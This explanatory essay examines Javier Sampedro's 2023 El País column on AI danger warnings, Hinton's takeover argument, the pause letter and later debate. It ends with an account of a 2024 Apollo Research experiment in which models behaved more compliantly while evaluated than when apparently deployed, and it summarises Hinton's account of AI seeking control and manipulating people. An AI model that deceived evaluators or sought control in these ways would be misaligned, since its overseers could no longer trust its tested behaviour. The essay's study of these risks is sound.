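# Javier Sampedro on the AI danger warnings of 2023

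## The three warnings of 2023 and the columnist who answered

Javier Sampedro, born in Madrid in 1960, is a Spanish molecular biologist who became a science journalist and writes opinion columns for the newspaper El País. In the spring of 2023 he joined a public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that had grown since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The argument intensified in March 2023, when OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next.

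Over about ten weeks, prominent people in the field issued three warnings. An open letter called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak about the dangers. Several hundred scientists and executives then signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sampedro's *The bright side of artificial intelligence* (2023) appeared in El País on 4 May, after the letter and Hinton's departure and almost four weeks before the statement.

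### From the laboratory to El País

Sampedro spent ten years in research before he wrote for a newspaper. He graduated in biology from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 1983 and finished his doctorate in 1988, according to Cortiñas Rovira's *La globalización del periodismo científico bajo patrones anglosajones* (2007). The doctorate was in genetics and molecular biology, according to the biographical note to Sampedro's *Estimular la demanda* (2008). He then worked in Madrid under the biologist Ginés Morata, and from 1991 to 1993 at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, worked. In 1991 he co-wrote a paper in *Nature* on a gene that shapes the fruit fly's body segments. After a master's degree in journalism, he joined the staff of El País in 1995.

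Cortiñas Rovira catalogued 532 of Sampedro's articles from 1998 to 2003 and interviewed him 25 times. He concluded that Sampedro had brought to Spain a British and American way of writing about science that used plain words, jokes, everyday metaphors and devices from fiction. When his editors wanted a piece on the prospects of genetic selection, Sampedro wrote a short story set in 2047. He held that a science writer's first responsibility is to be read, and in *Estimular la demanda* he urged colleagues to stop promoting cancer cures and write about the intellectual adventure of discovery. This evidence concerns his style, mostly in articles on biology and medicine, and can't establish what he thinks about AI, but it suggests some caution in reading his provocative lines as worked-out positions.

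### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

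Their main reason was a race between companies to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control." They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilization. They argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point," and the signatories replied that this point had come.

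The dangers on this list differ in kind. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a very large scale that humanity would survive. Propaganda and mass unemployment might be catastrophic, while replacement by machines would be existential. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its makers and users did not choose and they cannot stop it, might also be existential. Because the institute proposed one remedy for all these dangers, someone worried only about jobs or fake news could sign without holding a view on extinction.

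The six months were for developing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not want AI research in general to stop, and they wrote that humanity could enjoy "a flourishing future with AI."

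The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, addressed the obvious objections. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4," so the institute proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. It granted that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and that it might be wrong to expect machines with human-level general ability soon. To critics who thought the letter neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, it answered that these also deserved work. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. That example comes from molecular biology, Sampedro's former field.

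The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. In *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, Taylor (2023) counted more than 1,100 prominent early signatories, including Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Steve Wozniak of Apple. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The total later reached 31,810. Early reports of who had signed need some care because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added names without permission, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged.

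### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton made his resignation public on 1 May in an interview with the *New York Times*. He was 75 and had worked since 1972 on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analyzing data. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) recounts how Hinton and two students built a network in 2012 that taught itself to identify objects in photographs, and how Google then paid $44 million for their company. Hinton told Metz that part of him now regretted his life's work. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), a television interview of 9 May, he said that Google had behaved responsibly and that he wanted to talk without having to weigh its interests.

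For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that computers would learn better as engineers made them more like brains. On PBS he gave several reasons for dropping that belief. A Google chatbot called PaLM had explained to him why his jokes were funny, which was his private test of whether a machine understood anything. He also noted that a system like ChatGPT had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held far more general knowledge than any person. It therefore seemed to be better at packing information into its connections.

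The ease with which digital systems share what they learn finally convinced Hinton. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Engineers can run 10,000 identical copies of a network on different machines, feed each copy different data, and then combine the changes in their weights so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences. Hinton put the human rate at hundreds of bits a second and the digital rate at trillions.

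Hinton (2023) traced this advantage to the hardware in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk he gave that November. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but in return the same model runs identically on any of them, so its knowledge survives the loss of a machine. A computer that worked more like biology could run on very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own physical parts. Its knowledge would then fit only those parts and would be lost with them, unless a newer machine slowly learned to imitate the older one. Digital networks can also use backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting weights that scales better than any learning method yet found for the low-power computers.

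The point about copying is hard to dispute, since it follows from how digital computers work. The inference to superior intelligence is weaker. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) summarizes an interview in which Hinton said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times" more than one person. On PBS he said ChatGPT knew thousands of times more, so neither figure looks like a measurement. Knowledge is also only part of intelligence, as Hinton acknowledged when he told the BBC, in remarks that Taylor quotes, that GPT-4 reasoned less well than a person and that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. The speed of improvement worried him. In The Independent's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google and gives warning about the future*, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

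Hinton described two fears in his interviews that month, and on PBS he carefully distinguished them. One was misuse, in which the machine carries out a user's harmful wishes. He spoke of fake videos that manipulate voters and of "robot soldiers." He wanted prison sentences for fakes like those for counterfeiting money. According to Hamilton, he also suggested a weapons agreement modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Hamilton noted that the convention had not prevented chemical attacks in Syria. Such misuse could be catastrophic even if the machine is no smarter than its owner.

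Hinton's other fear, which he called "existential," was that machines would outsmart people and take control. He explained how this could happen at a conference on 3 May, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He argued that sooner or later somebody will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, or intermediate aims that serve a larger one. A capable system will find that having more control helps with almost any aim. If it is much smarter than people, it will also be good at manipulating them, so it can get them to do what it cannot do itself. None of this requires malice. The step most open to doubt is the middle one, where the system goes from having a useful subgoal to getting "carried away" with pursuing it. Hinton offered this as a worry, without experimental evidence.

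The fears combine in what Hinton called a "nightmare scenario," in which a ruler like Vladimir Putin lets military robots create their own subgoals and the robots come to seek power. Hinton expected rival states to cooperate against a machine takeover, as they had against nuclear war, because none of them would gain from it. He was less hopeful that governments would act against fakes, since some politicians benefit from them. On PBS he gave no numerical estimate of the chance of a takeover, though he did in later years, and he called it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic.

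He had not signed the pause letter. On PBS he called its demand "completely unrealistic," because AI was too useful in medicine, materials science and weather forecasting for anyone to stop it. He told El País that the letter was "completely naive," according to a news report carried by the Mammoth Times. This is slightly at odds with his remark in The Independent that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. He seems to have thought a halt sensible in principle but impossible given the competition between companies and between the United States and China. He asked instead for more money and effort to go toward AI's dangers. He estimated that 99 percent of spending went on developing AI and 1 percent on its dangers, and he wanted the split to be closer to even.

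### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, published the shortest of the warnings. Its *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to a short preamble, the statement is brief because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that a growing number of them shared that concern.

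Hinton signed this time, as did Bengio, Russell and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology among them, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

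The sentence specifies no policy measure, deadline or responsible body, and a chief executive could sign it without changing anything at his company. In the press release, which was not part of what people signed, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action on the scale of past cooperation against nuclear war. He argued that the world should set up institutions early because COVID-19 had caught it off guard. He also listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks to deal with at the same time.

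A critic therefore has to answer each warning differently. One can accept the danger and still reject the pause letter because a halt would fail, as Hinton did. Hinton's own warning is a scientist's testimony, so a critic has to engage with his reasoning about learning and control or give reasons to distrust his judgment. The extinction statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no argument. To oppose it, a critic would have to hold that extinction is too improbable for that ranking, or that attention to it draws effort away from more pressing harms.

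### The debate in Spanish newspapers

Spanish readers met these warnings amid heavy coverage of AI. For *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) collected 912 articles that mentioned AI, published between 23 April and 23 May 2023 in 12 general newspapers, half of which started in print and half online. AI-assisted coding software labeled passages by subject, and the researchers kept those whose labels contained a form of the word "ethics." They checked these by hand, split or added some, and sorted the resulting 344 quotations by theme and speaker.

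The risk that AI might destroy humanity accounted for 11.5 percent, the same as the call for ethical standards. Malicious use followed at 10.1 percent. The destruction of humanity had a 15.3 percent share in the older newspapers and 7.6 percent in the online ones. It made up 25.7 percent of the contributions from representatives of technology companies, but only 6.4 percent of those from independent experts and scientists. González-Arias and López-García found it paradoxical that people building the technology would raise this risk so often, and they did not settle on a motive. One speaker in *El Mundo* offered the explanation that those who want to control the power of AI also create the fear of it.

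The researchers describe the debate as predominantly "technopessimist," which is a strong word for these figures. The destruction of humanity tied for first among 14 themes, with roughly one quotation in nine. The percentages cover only quotations about ethics, so they can't show how much of all AI coverage dealt with extinction, and the filter could have missed articles that discussed the danger in other terms. The researchers caution that they chose the month arbitrarily and that 12 newspapers do not represent the whole Spanish press. Their period ends a week before the extinction statement. El País supplied 36 of the articles but only 15 of the quotations, too few to characterize the newspaper or one of its columnists. Across all 12 papers, the potential benefits of AI made up 5.6 percent of the quotations, about half the share for the destruction of humanity. Sampedro chose to write about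 the benefits on 4 May.

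## What Sampedro wrote in answer

Sampedro's column has fewer than 500 words, and three of its five paragraphs are about proteins. He discusses the dangers of AI only in the opening paragraph and the last two sentences. Any account of his view therefore depends on a few phrases, most of them jokes or metaphors.

### Hinton, Musk, Harari and James Bond

Sampedro starts by writing that Hinton, Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari have all "spoken out against ChatGPT." This is a loose summary, because the pause letter Musk and Harari had signed would have left the existing chatbot running, and Hinton feared the way digital systems learn in general. Sampedro mentions neither the letter nor Hinton's reasons for leaving Google.

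The day before, 3 May, El País had also run an opinion piece about the proposed pause, written by Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist with a doctorate in AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2023), a notice in a Spanish pediatrics journal.

With so many prominent people attacking AI, Sampedro continues, it is a good moment to recall what it could do to advance knowledge and relieve suffering. He expects this to annoy people amid the "clamor against the perversity of machines." The clamor was fairly new. In an earlier study, González-Arias and López-García had found that Spanish newspapers mostly treated ChatGPT as a significant advance during its first hundred days, though its errors showed it was immature. By the time of Sampedro's column, people quoted in the press were comparing AI to nuclear weapons and describing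 a technological cold war between the United States and China. The two studies covered different questions, so comparing them can't show how far opinion had moved, but their findings fit his sense that the mood had darkened.

Sampedro then writes that the "vulgar villains of James Bond" have gone out of style, so anyone who casts AI as the bad guy has to give it nuances and contradictions, foreseeable objectives, relevant skills, "political darker sides" and some scientific lights. This is advice on how to write a character, and it fits the devices from fiction that Cortiñas Rovira found throughout Sampedro's journalism.

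Taken literally, the advice is about how people portray AI and doesn't address how dangerous it is. A Bond villain wants to rule or destroy the world and seldom has a convincing reason. A villain with foreseeable objectives and relevant skills would be more believable and could be more frightening. It would also resemble the power-seeking machine Hinton had described the day before the column appeared. Sampedro does not pursue this idea and spends the next three paragraphs on AI's scientific benefits. He gives no examples of its political dangers, although propaganda, faked videos and job losses were all in the news that week.

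### The argument from proteins

His case for AI begins with basic biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds and can follow one another in any order. They differ in size, in electric charge (some positive, others negative), and in whether they attract or repel water. The resulting attractions and repulsions fold the chain into a particular three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, but working out the shape from the order is extremely difficult.

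Sampedro calls AlphaFold AI's greatest contribution to science. By his account, it had worked out the shapes of 200 million proteins from their sequences.

He then turns from predicting the shapes of proteins to designing new ones. A chain of two amino acids has 20 × 20, or 400, possible sequences, and a chain of three has 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. Each further amino acid multiplies the total by 20, so a chain of 300, which he gives as the length of a typical protein, has 20³⁰⁰ possible sequences. He calls this a number that people can't even imagine. It is about 10³⁹⁰, whereas physicists estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

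Evolution has had almost four billion years to try these possibilities, and Sampedro writes that it has tried only a minuscule fraction. A rough calculation supports him. If living things had produced 10³⁶ new sequences every second for four billion years, a far too generous assumption, they would have tried about 10⁵³ in all, or one in every 10³³⁷. Even if each of AlphaFold's 200 million shapes belonged to a different protein of 300 amino acids, together they would account for about one possible sequence in 10³⁸².

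Besides lack of time, Sampedro points out that evolution stops searching once something solves the immediate problem. He calls biology "the art of the passable," a pun on the old definition of politics as the art of the possible. A protein that works tolerably well can therefore persist even if a much better one is possible. He concludes that there are treasures among the proteins nature never tried, and that AI now puts them within reach. The arithmetic firmly supports the claim that the number of untried proteins is vast, but it can't establish how many are useful. Most random chains might do nothing useful, and he offers no estimate.

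No computer could try 10³⁹⁰ sequences one by one either, so Sampedro's argument needs a way to search them, which he finds in the technology behind ChatGPT. He writes that proteins, like the genes that code for them, are texts, so large language models can process them. A model trained on ordinary writing learns which words tend to follow others, and one trained on protein sequences learns the same kind of regularity in an alphabet of 20 letters. It can then generate chains that no organism has made but that follow the patterns of working proteins. Sampedro says these are the same models ChatGPT uses. The method is the same, but a protein model has to be trained on proteins.

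He gives two examples. The computer scientist Ali Madani and his colleagues had used language models to generate proteins with new sequences. These proteins could speed up chemical reactions or block natural proteins. The company Generate had built an algorithm, Chroma, that better predicted long-distance interactions within a protein. Two amino acids far apart on the chain can end up side by side once it folds, so a model that correctly predicts only the interactions between neighbors will get the shape wrong. He adds that half a dozen other companies were doing similar work.

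The biology lesson connects with the warnings only in the passage on language models. Sampedro opened with people who had spoken out against ChatGPT, and here he says that its method can also design proteins for use in medicine. He seems to imply that anyone who condemns the chatbot's technology wholesale condemns the medical work too. He returns to the danger only in his sign-off.

### "Watch over its owner"

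After calling AI a powerful tool for science and medicine, Sampedro ends by clearing the machine of blame and putting its owner under suspicion: "Don't shoot the robot. Watch over its owner." The English is presumably a translation, and "watch over", which usually means "protect", must here mean "keep an eye on".

This is the column's only recommendation, and Sampedro doesn't say which owners he means, who should watch them or what to look for. He might mean companies, governments or anyone with access to a powerful system. The owners he names are Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Generate, and he presents both as sources of good science. The preceding paragraphs give no reason to watch either of them.

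Sampedro's closing advice to watch the robot's owner reflects Hinton's worry about misuse, not Hinton's fear of a machine takeover, because a robot whose owner needs watching is still doing what the owner wants. Many people in Spain had similar concerns. In the ethical debate that González-Arias and López-García analyzed, 8.8 percent of the quotations were about the responsibility of technology companies and another 7.7 percent were about regulation.

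### The January 2024 essay and other columns

Sampedro returned to the subject on 5 January 2024 in an El País essay, *Inteligencia artificial: el miedo no es un argumento* ("Artificial intelligence: fear is not an argument"). The only evidence from the essay itself is one passage about how the technology works, although the title sounds like a verdict on the warnings. Álvarez Cantalapiedra (2024) quotes the passage to explain neural networks in *Luces, sombras y riesgos de la inteligencia artificial*, his introduction to an issue of the Spanish journal *Papeles*.

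In that passage Sampedro describes artificial neurons stacked in layers. Each neuron takes in many signals from the layer below and sends one to the layer above, much as a natural neuron receives signals through many dendrites and sends them out through one axon. The information becomes more abstract from layer to layer, as it does in the part of the human brain that handles vision. In a network that recognizes photographs, for instance, a low layer might respond to edges, a higher one to an eye or a wheel, and the top one to a whole face or car.

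The explanation is clear but does not mention danger. The title does not show whose fear Sampedro meant or what he would have considered a proper argument, and it may not be his, since editors often write newspaper headlines. The essay is therefore not evidence that he dismissed the warnings.

His other columns offer similarly limited hints. The one closest to "Watch over its owner" is *The internet is not theirs*, in which he argues, according to El País's one-line English summary, that information, education and knowledge should not depend, at least not exclusively, on the arbitrary decisions of a few Silicon Valley billionaires. This suggests that his suspicion of owners was more than a neat way to end a column, and that by political darker sides he might have meant private power over public goods. However, the summary does not mention AI.

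Another column is about Harari. According to the summary in El País, doubts about the intellectual rigor of his work remained years after the book that made him a global phenomenon. Those doubts might lead a reader to discount Harari as one of the three names in the May column, though Sampedro does not make that argument there. They would not affect Hinton's standing, which rests on decades of research into neural networks.

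His writing on biotechnology may reveal more about how he thinks. One El País summary reports incredible results from a dozen gene-editing projects for crops in Africa and criticizes European countries for repressing the technology for more than 20 years under pressure from certain environmental groups. Another describes a Brazilian plan to protect 70 million people from dengue fever by releasing modified insects. A third remembers Ian Wilmut, a scientist caught up in the controversy over cloning, as an honest man in the eye of a storm. In the crops and Wilmut columns, Sampedro seems to side with a technology or a scientist against public hostility, as he does with AI in May 2023. The resemblance makes his impatience with the clamor easier to understand, but it is weak evidence about existential risk because edited crops don't pursue their own aims and nobody fears they will outsmart people.

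He also knew about AI's connection with weapons. According to El País's summary, one of his columns traces the field's origins to secret military research during the Second World War. Another is about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who helped create the atomic bomb. Neither summary links this history to the warnings of 2023.

No known column by Sampedro is about the pause letter or the extinction statement. His May column appeared before the Center for AI Safety published the statement, so it can't be a reply to it.

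### Credible, overstated or a distraction

Sampedro gives no probability for any harm, and he does not discuss extinction or loss of control. Readers must therefore infer his position on existential risk, and his words can support more than one reading.

The best evidence that Sampedro thought the danger overstated is his dismissive phrasing, which people seldom use about a danger they think others have judged correctly. He compares the prevailing picture of AI to a James Bond villain and calls the criticism a clamor. He also suggests that the critics believe in the "perversity" of machines, though Hinton, at least, did not, since his argument didn't depend on machines being malicious.

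However, Sampedro objects to the quality of the portrait. Someone can find a picture of a threat crude and still take the threat seriously, as a doctor might object to a lurid film about an epidemic. He gives no idea of the risk's real size, which he would have needed to show that people had exaggerated it. He also doesn't dispute any step in Hinton's reasoning about how digital systems learn or why they might seek control. The column is good evidence that he found the public discussion one-sided, but much weaker evidence that he thought the risk was small.

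Whether Sampedro found the danger credible depends on which danger is meant. He plainly took misuse seriously, since he ended the column on the need to watch the owners. His column on Silicon Valley suggests the same. It is less clear how bad he thought misuse could get, and nothing in the column suggests a risk on the scale of a pandemic.

The column gives almost no evidence of what Sampedro thought about existential risk. He mentions the effects of machines on civilization only when describing what other people were clamoring about. His phrase "foreseeable objectives" might hint at a system with aims of its own, but it is weak evidence because it occurs in a sentence about how to write a convincing villain. His silence doesn't prove disbelief. He had set out to write a short column about the benefits of AI, and could easily have left extinction out whatever he thought of it.

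That leaves the possibility that he saw the warnings as a distraction. People who hold this view usually argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Álvarez Cantalapiedra makes a version of this argument in the same introduction where he quotes Sampedro on neurons. He writes about automated systems that decide which families deserve public money, who gets a loan and whom the authorities investigate for fraud, and about the energy, water and metals that AI consumes. He also criticizes "P(doom)," Silicon Valley's popular term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy civilization and the human species. He thinks it isn't a scientific measure and mainly reveals the vanity of people who like to imagine they are able to end the world. He argues that the real threat is the mentality of those who run the industry.

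Sampedro shares some of that distrust of owners, but he does not make these arguments himself, and the quotation about neurons does not commit him to them. The May column does not mention present victims, biased systems or environmental costs. He thinks the critics have neglected the good that AI can do in the laboratory and the clinic. He might well have felt that the clamor was drowning out the science and distracting from those benefits, but he does not ask anyone to stop talking about the danger. His list of what a fair portrait of AI should contain includes the darker political sides, and he adds the scientific benefits at the end after a "yes," as if conceding that readers might not expect them there.

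## Whether his arguments meet the warnings

Sampedro responded to the alarm of May 2023 by pointing to the good that AI can do in biology and advising readers to watch the robot's owner. He did not offer either point as a rebuttal of Hinton or the pause letter, so judging them as rebuttals holds a short column to a higher standard than he set for it. They are still worth judging because both are common replies to warnings about AI, and other writers have since argued the point about owners at much greater length.

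### What a benefit can answer

A medicine that AI helps to design does nothing to stop a later system from escaping control, but it does mean that stopping AI work would sacrifice more good. Suppose a pause lasts *t* months, and the delayed work would have done an amount of good *b* each month. Let *r* be the amount by which the pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *L* the harm the catastrophe would do. The pause is worthwhile if *r* × *L* is greater than *b* × *t*.

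Sampedro's protein example increases *b* but doesn't change *L* or *r*, and *r* depends on what laboratories and governments would do with the time. This also explains how Hinton could fear a takeover and still reject the letter. He thought nobody would stop, which puts *r* close to zero however great the danger.

The trouble with such sums is that if *L* stands for human extinction, even a tiny *r* can outweigh any number of medicines. The Spanish philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez (2026), in *El apocalipsis*, distrusts this way of reasoning. He complains that people who warn of superintelligence insist on taking it very seriously even at a much lower probability, because the effects would be so large, and that they speak too confidently about what nobody knows. His objection is a strong one against anyone who treats a guess at *r* as a finding. But it doesn't help Sampedro's case much,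 because nobody has measured the future value of untried proteins either.

The benefits argument therefore applies mainly to the pause letter. Hinton asked for more money and effort to address AI's dangers, and those who signed the extinction statement asked for those dangers to be made a priority. Governments could do both while protein research continued at nearly full speed.

Hinton already accepted Sampedro's premise that AI could benefit science. In 2023 he gave medicine as one reason why nobody would halt AI. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that in an April 2025 interview Hinton still saw reason for optimism about health care, drug development and education, and put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent. Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaFold, also knew what AI could do for science, and he signed the extinction statement.

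Sampedro could have made a better case for the benefits. Some patients would die during a delay, and their deaths would be a loss even if the treatment arrived six months later. AI might also reduce other dangers. A laboratory that could quickly design a protein to block a new virus would be useful in a pandemic, one of the two risks that the extinction statement lists alongside AI.

The same skill could also do harm. Diéguez recounts an argument by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar that AI could cause a global disaster without being superintelligent, if it were powerful enough to help somebody make a lethal biological weapon. A list of medical uses can't show whether the skill would do more good than harm.

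### From AlphaFold to GPT-6

In 2023 a supporter of the pause could easily have answered Sampedro that researchers could keep AlphaFold, because it is a specialized tool and the signatories wanted to stop only the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4. The protein language models in his column were a slightly harder case because they used the same method as ChatGPT, but researchers could build them without building a stronger chatbot.

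That answer has become weaker. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The detailed figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In one experiment, GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target.

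For comparison, 凤凰网 cites RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model whose developers reported a 19 percent success rate in their original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the general model is better at this task.

GPT-6 models did much better at altering proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new sequences, or 70 percent, bound. In a related test on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 fragments still bound. These are easier problems because the original molecule already attaches to its target.

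OpenAI also ran a computer test called MotifBench, in which a model must design a protein around a given structural feature. The company's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7 percent of its designs, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the result in a laboratory.

A halt to general models would now delay some useful biology, which supports Sampedro's side. But a pause like the one in the letter would leave specialized tools running, so the size of the loss depends on what general models add to them. For new binding proteins, general models seem to add little so far, and OpenAI's own experiment relied partly on specialized models. MotifBench suggests that this may change soon. Binding is also only an early step toward a medicine, which has to be safe and effective in people.

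The more lasting effect is on the choice governments face. In 2023 a government could have paused the general systems that worried the signatories and kept the protein tools. As general systems become good at biology, the medical benefit and the feared loss of control increasingly come from the same systems, and a government finds it harder to prevent the loss of control without delaying the medical benefit.

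Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a developer has decided the benefits of a new model can wait, though it falls well short of the pause letter's call for every laboratory to stop training.

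### The case against the owners

Sampedro wrote two short sentences about the robot and its owner. Nuria Oliver (2023) had published *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* in the same newspaper the day before, arguing in full that the trouble lies with the companies. She wrote that society had never collectively agreed to a race for AI and that the mass release of unregulated algorithms was not inevitable. In her view, companies had chosen it for profit and power, and public institutions had failed to react in time.

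Oliver listed harms that particular companies could be held responsible for. The companies used people's data without explicit consent and paid meager wages to the workers who label it. Their systems discriminated, generated false content, manipulated behavior and had a large carbon footprint. Power was concentrating in an oligopoly of companies and their billionaire owners. She wanted regulation and public education to address these harms, and thought the fear of a "hypothetical superhuman and uncontrolled AI" drew attention away from them.

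Her practical objections to the pause letter hold up well. She asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean when OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4. She also pointed out that nobody could build a system of governance in six months, since the European Union had already spent more than two years on its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had conceded much of this in its answers to critics.

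Oliver was less fair about what the letter left out. She called the concentration of power "noticeably absent," although the signatories had objected to unelected technology leaders making decisions about AI. She also read the letter through longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the very distant future, and described a vision of trillions of digital beings colonizing space. The letter contains no such vision, and a person could sign it simply out of concern for people now alive.

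Oliver asked whether humanity really faced a threat of extinction but did not examine how it might happen. Her argument is about priorities. It would still apply if the risk were real but small or distant, though it can't show that the risk is small.

Diéguez took the case against the owners further in September 2026, in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, an essay for the magazine *Letras Libres*. According to the magazine's summary, the true danger is the elite that controls AI and stirs up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will let it act without regulation.

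His February essay explains how such a fear could serve the people who spread it. By his account, Silicon Valley's magnates claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity, while one that shared human interests would save it. They also claim that only they know how to build the good kind, so governments must leave them free to work quickly. Diéguez concludes that containing Silicon Valley is both more urgent and easier than containing AI.

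The best point in favor of Sampedro's advice is that a machine's owner is easier to control than the machine. A company has directors, bank accounts and a registered office, so a court can enforce orders against it. Nobody knows how to give enforceable orders to a machine that is much cleverer than a judge. Even someone who agrees with Hinton about the machine might therefore reasonably try to control its owner first.

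Diéguez's argument about motives is weaker. He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the executives were sincere. The reply was that many might be truly frightened but that apocalyptic talk was also a powerful marketing tool, and he wrote that he suspected marketing too. A chatbot's answer is not evidence of what executives think. The Spanish newspaper study of 2023 better supports his suspicion, because in it company representatives raised the destruction of humanity far more often than independent experts did.

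Events that month also complicated his claim. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. Executives who wanted only to be left alone would have little reason to ask for that. A cynic could answer that they can call for a slowdown without acting on it. A self-interested warning can still be true, and Hinton gave his after leaving his company.

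### Why a good owner may not be enough

Hinton's fear applies even when a machine's owner is honest, careful and closely supervised. If the machine comes to seek control as a subgoal of some harmless task, its owner could still be unable to stop it.

He has since compared humanity to someone with a cute tiger cub, telling CBS in the April 2025 interview that Nolan describes that the owner should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. The comparison fits his disagreement with Sampedro, because watching the cub's owner would not make the adult tiger any safer. But tigers inherit their instincts from ancestors that lived by killing. An AI system has no such ancestry, and whether training would give it anything similar is the question at issue.

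The same caution applies to Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent, which he himself called a "wild guess." He was more confident only that the chance of a takeover was between 1 and 99 percent, a range he thought nearly all experts could accept. Diéguez mentions a similar estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI this century at one in ten. The two figures are close, but neither is a measurement, so their agreement proves little. They are useful mainly as a sign of how seriously both men take the danger. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) still found Hinton hopeful only if people recognize a real prospect of catastrophe, or even extinction.

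Wright sets Hinton against Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who argues that researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, dark surprises. Wright replies that the field has already had several surprises, and he describes a 2024 Apollo Research experiment that bears on control. The experimenters let AI models find a fake memo indicating that they were still being evaluated and would not go into use if they failed. The models also learned that the evaluators wanted behavior that conflicted with the models' original instructions. Several models complied with the evaluators more often during the evaluation than afterward, when they seemed to be in use.

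The models were protecting benign instructions. The researchers had designed the situation to give them a reason to deceive, so the experiment can't show how often such deception happens in ordinary use. It does lend some support to Hinton's reasoning, because the models misled their supervisors to keep an aim, and nobody had asked them to.

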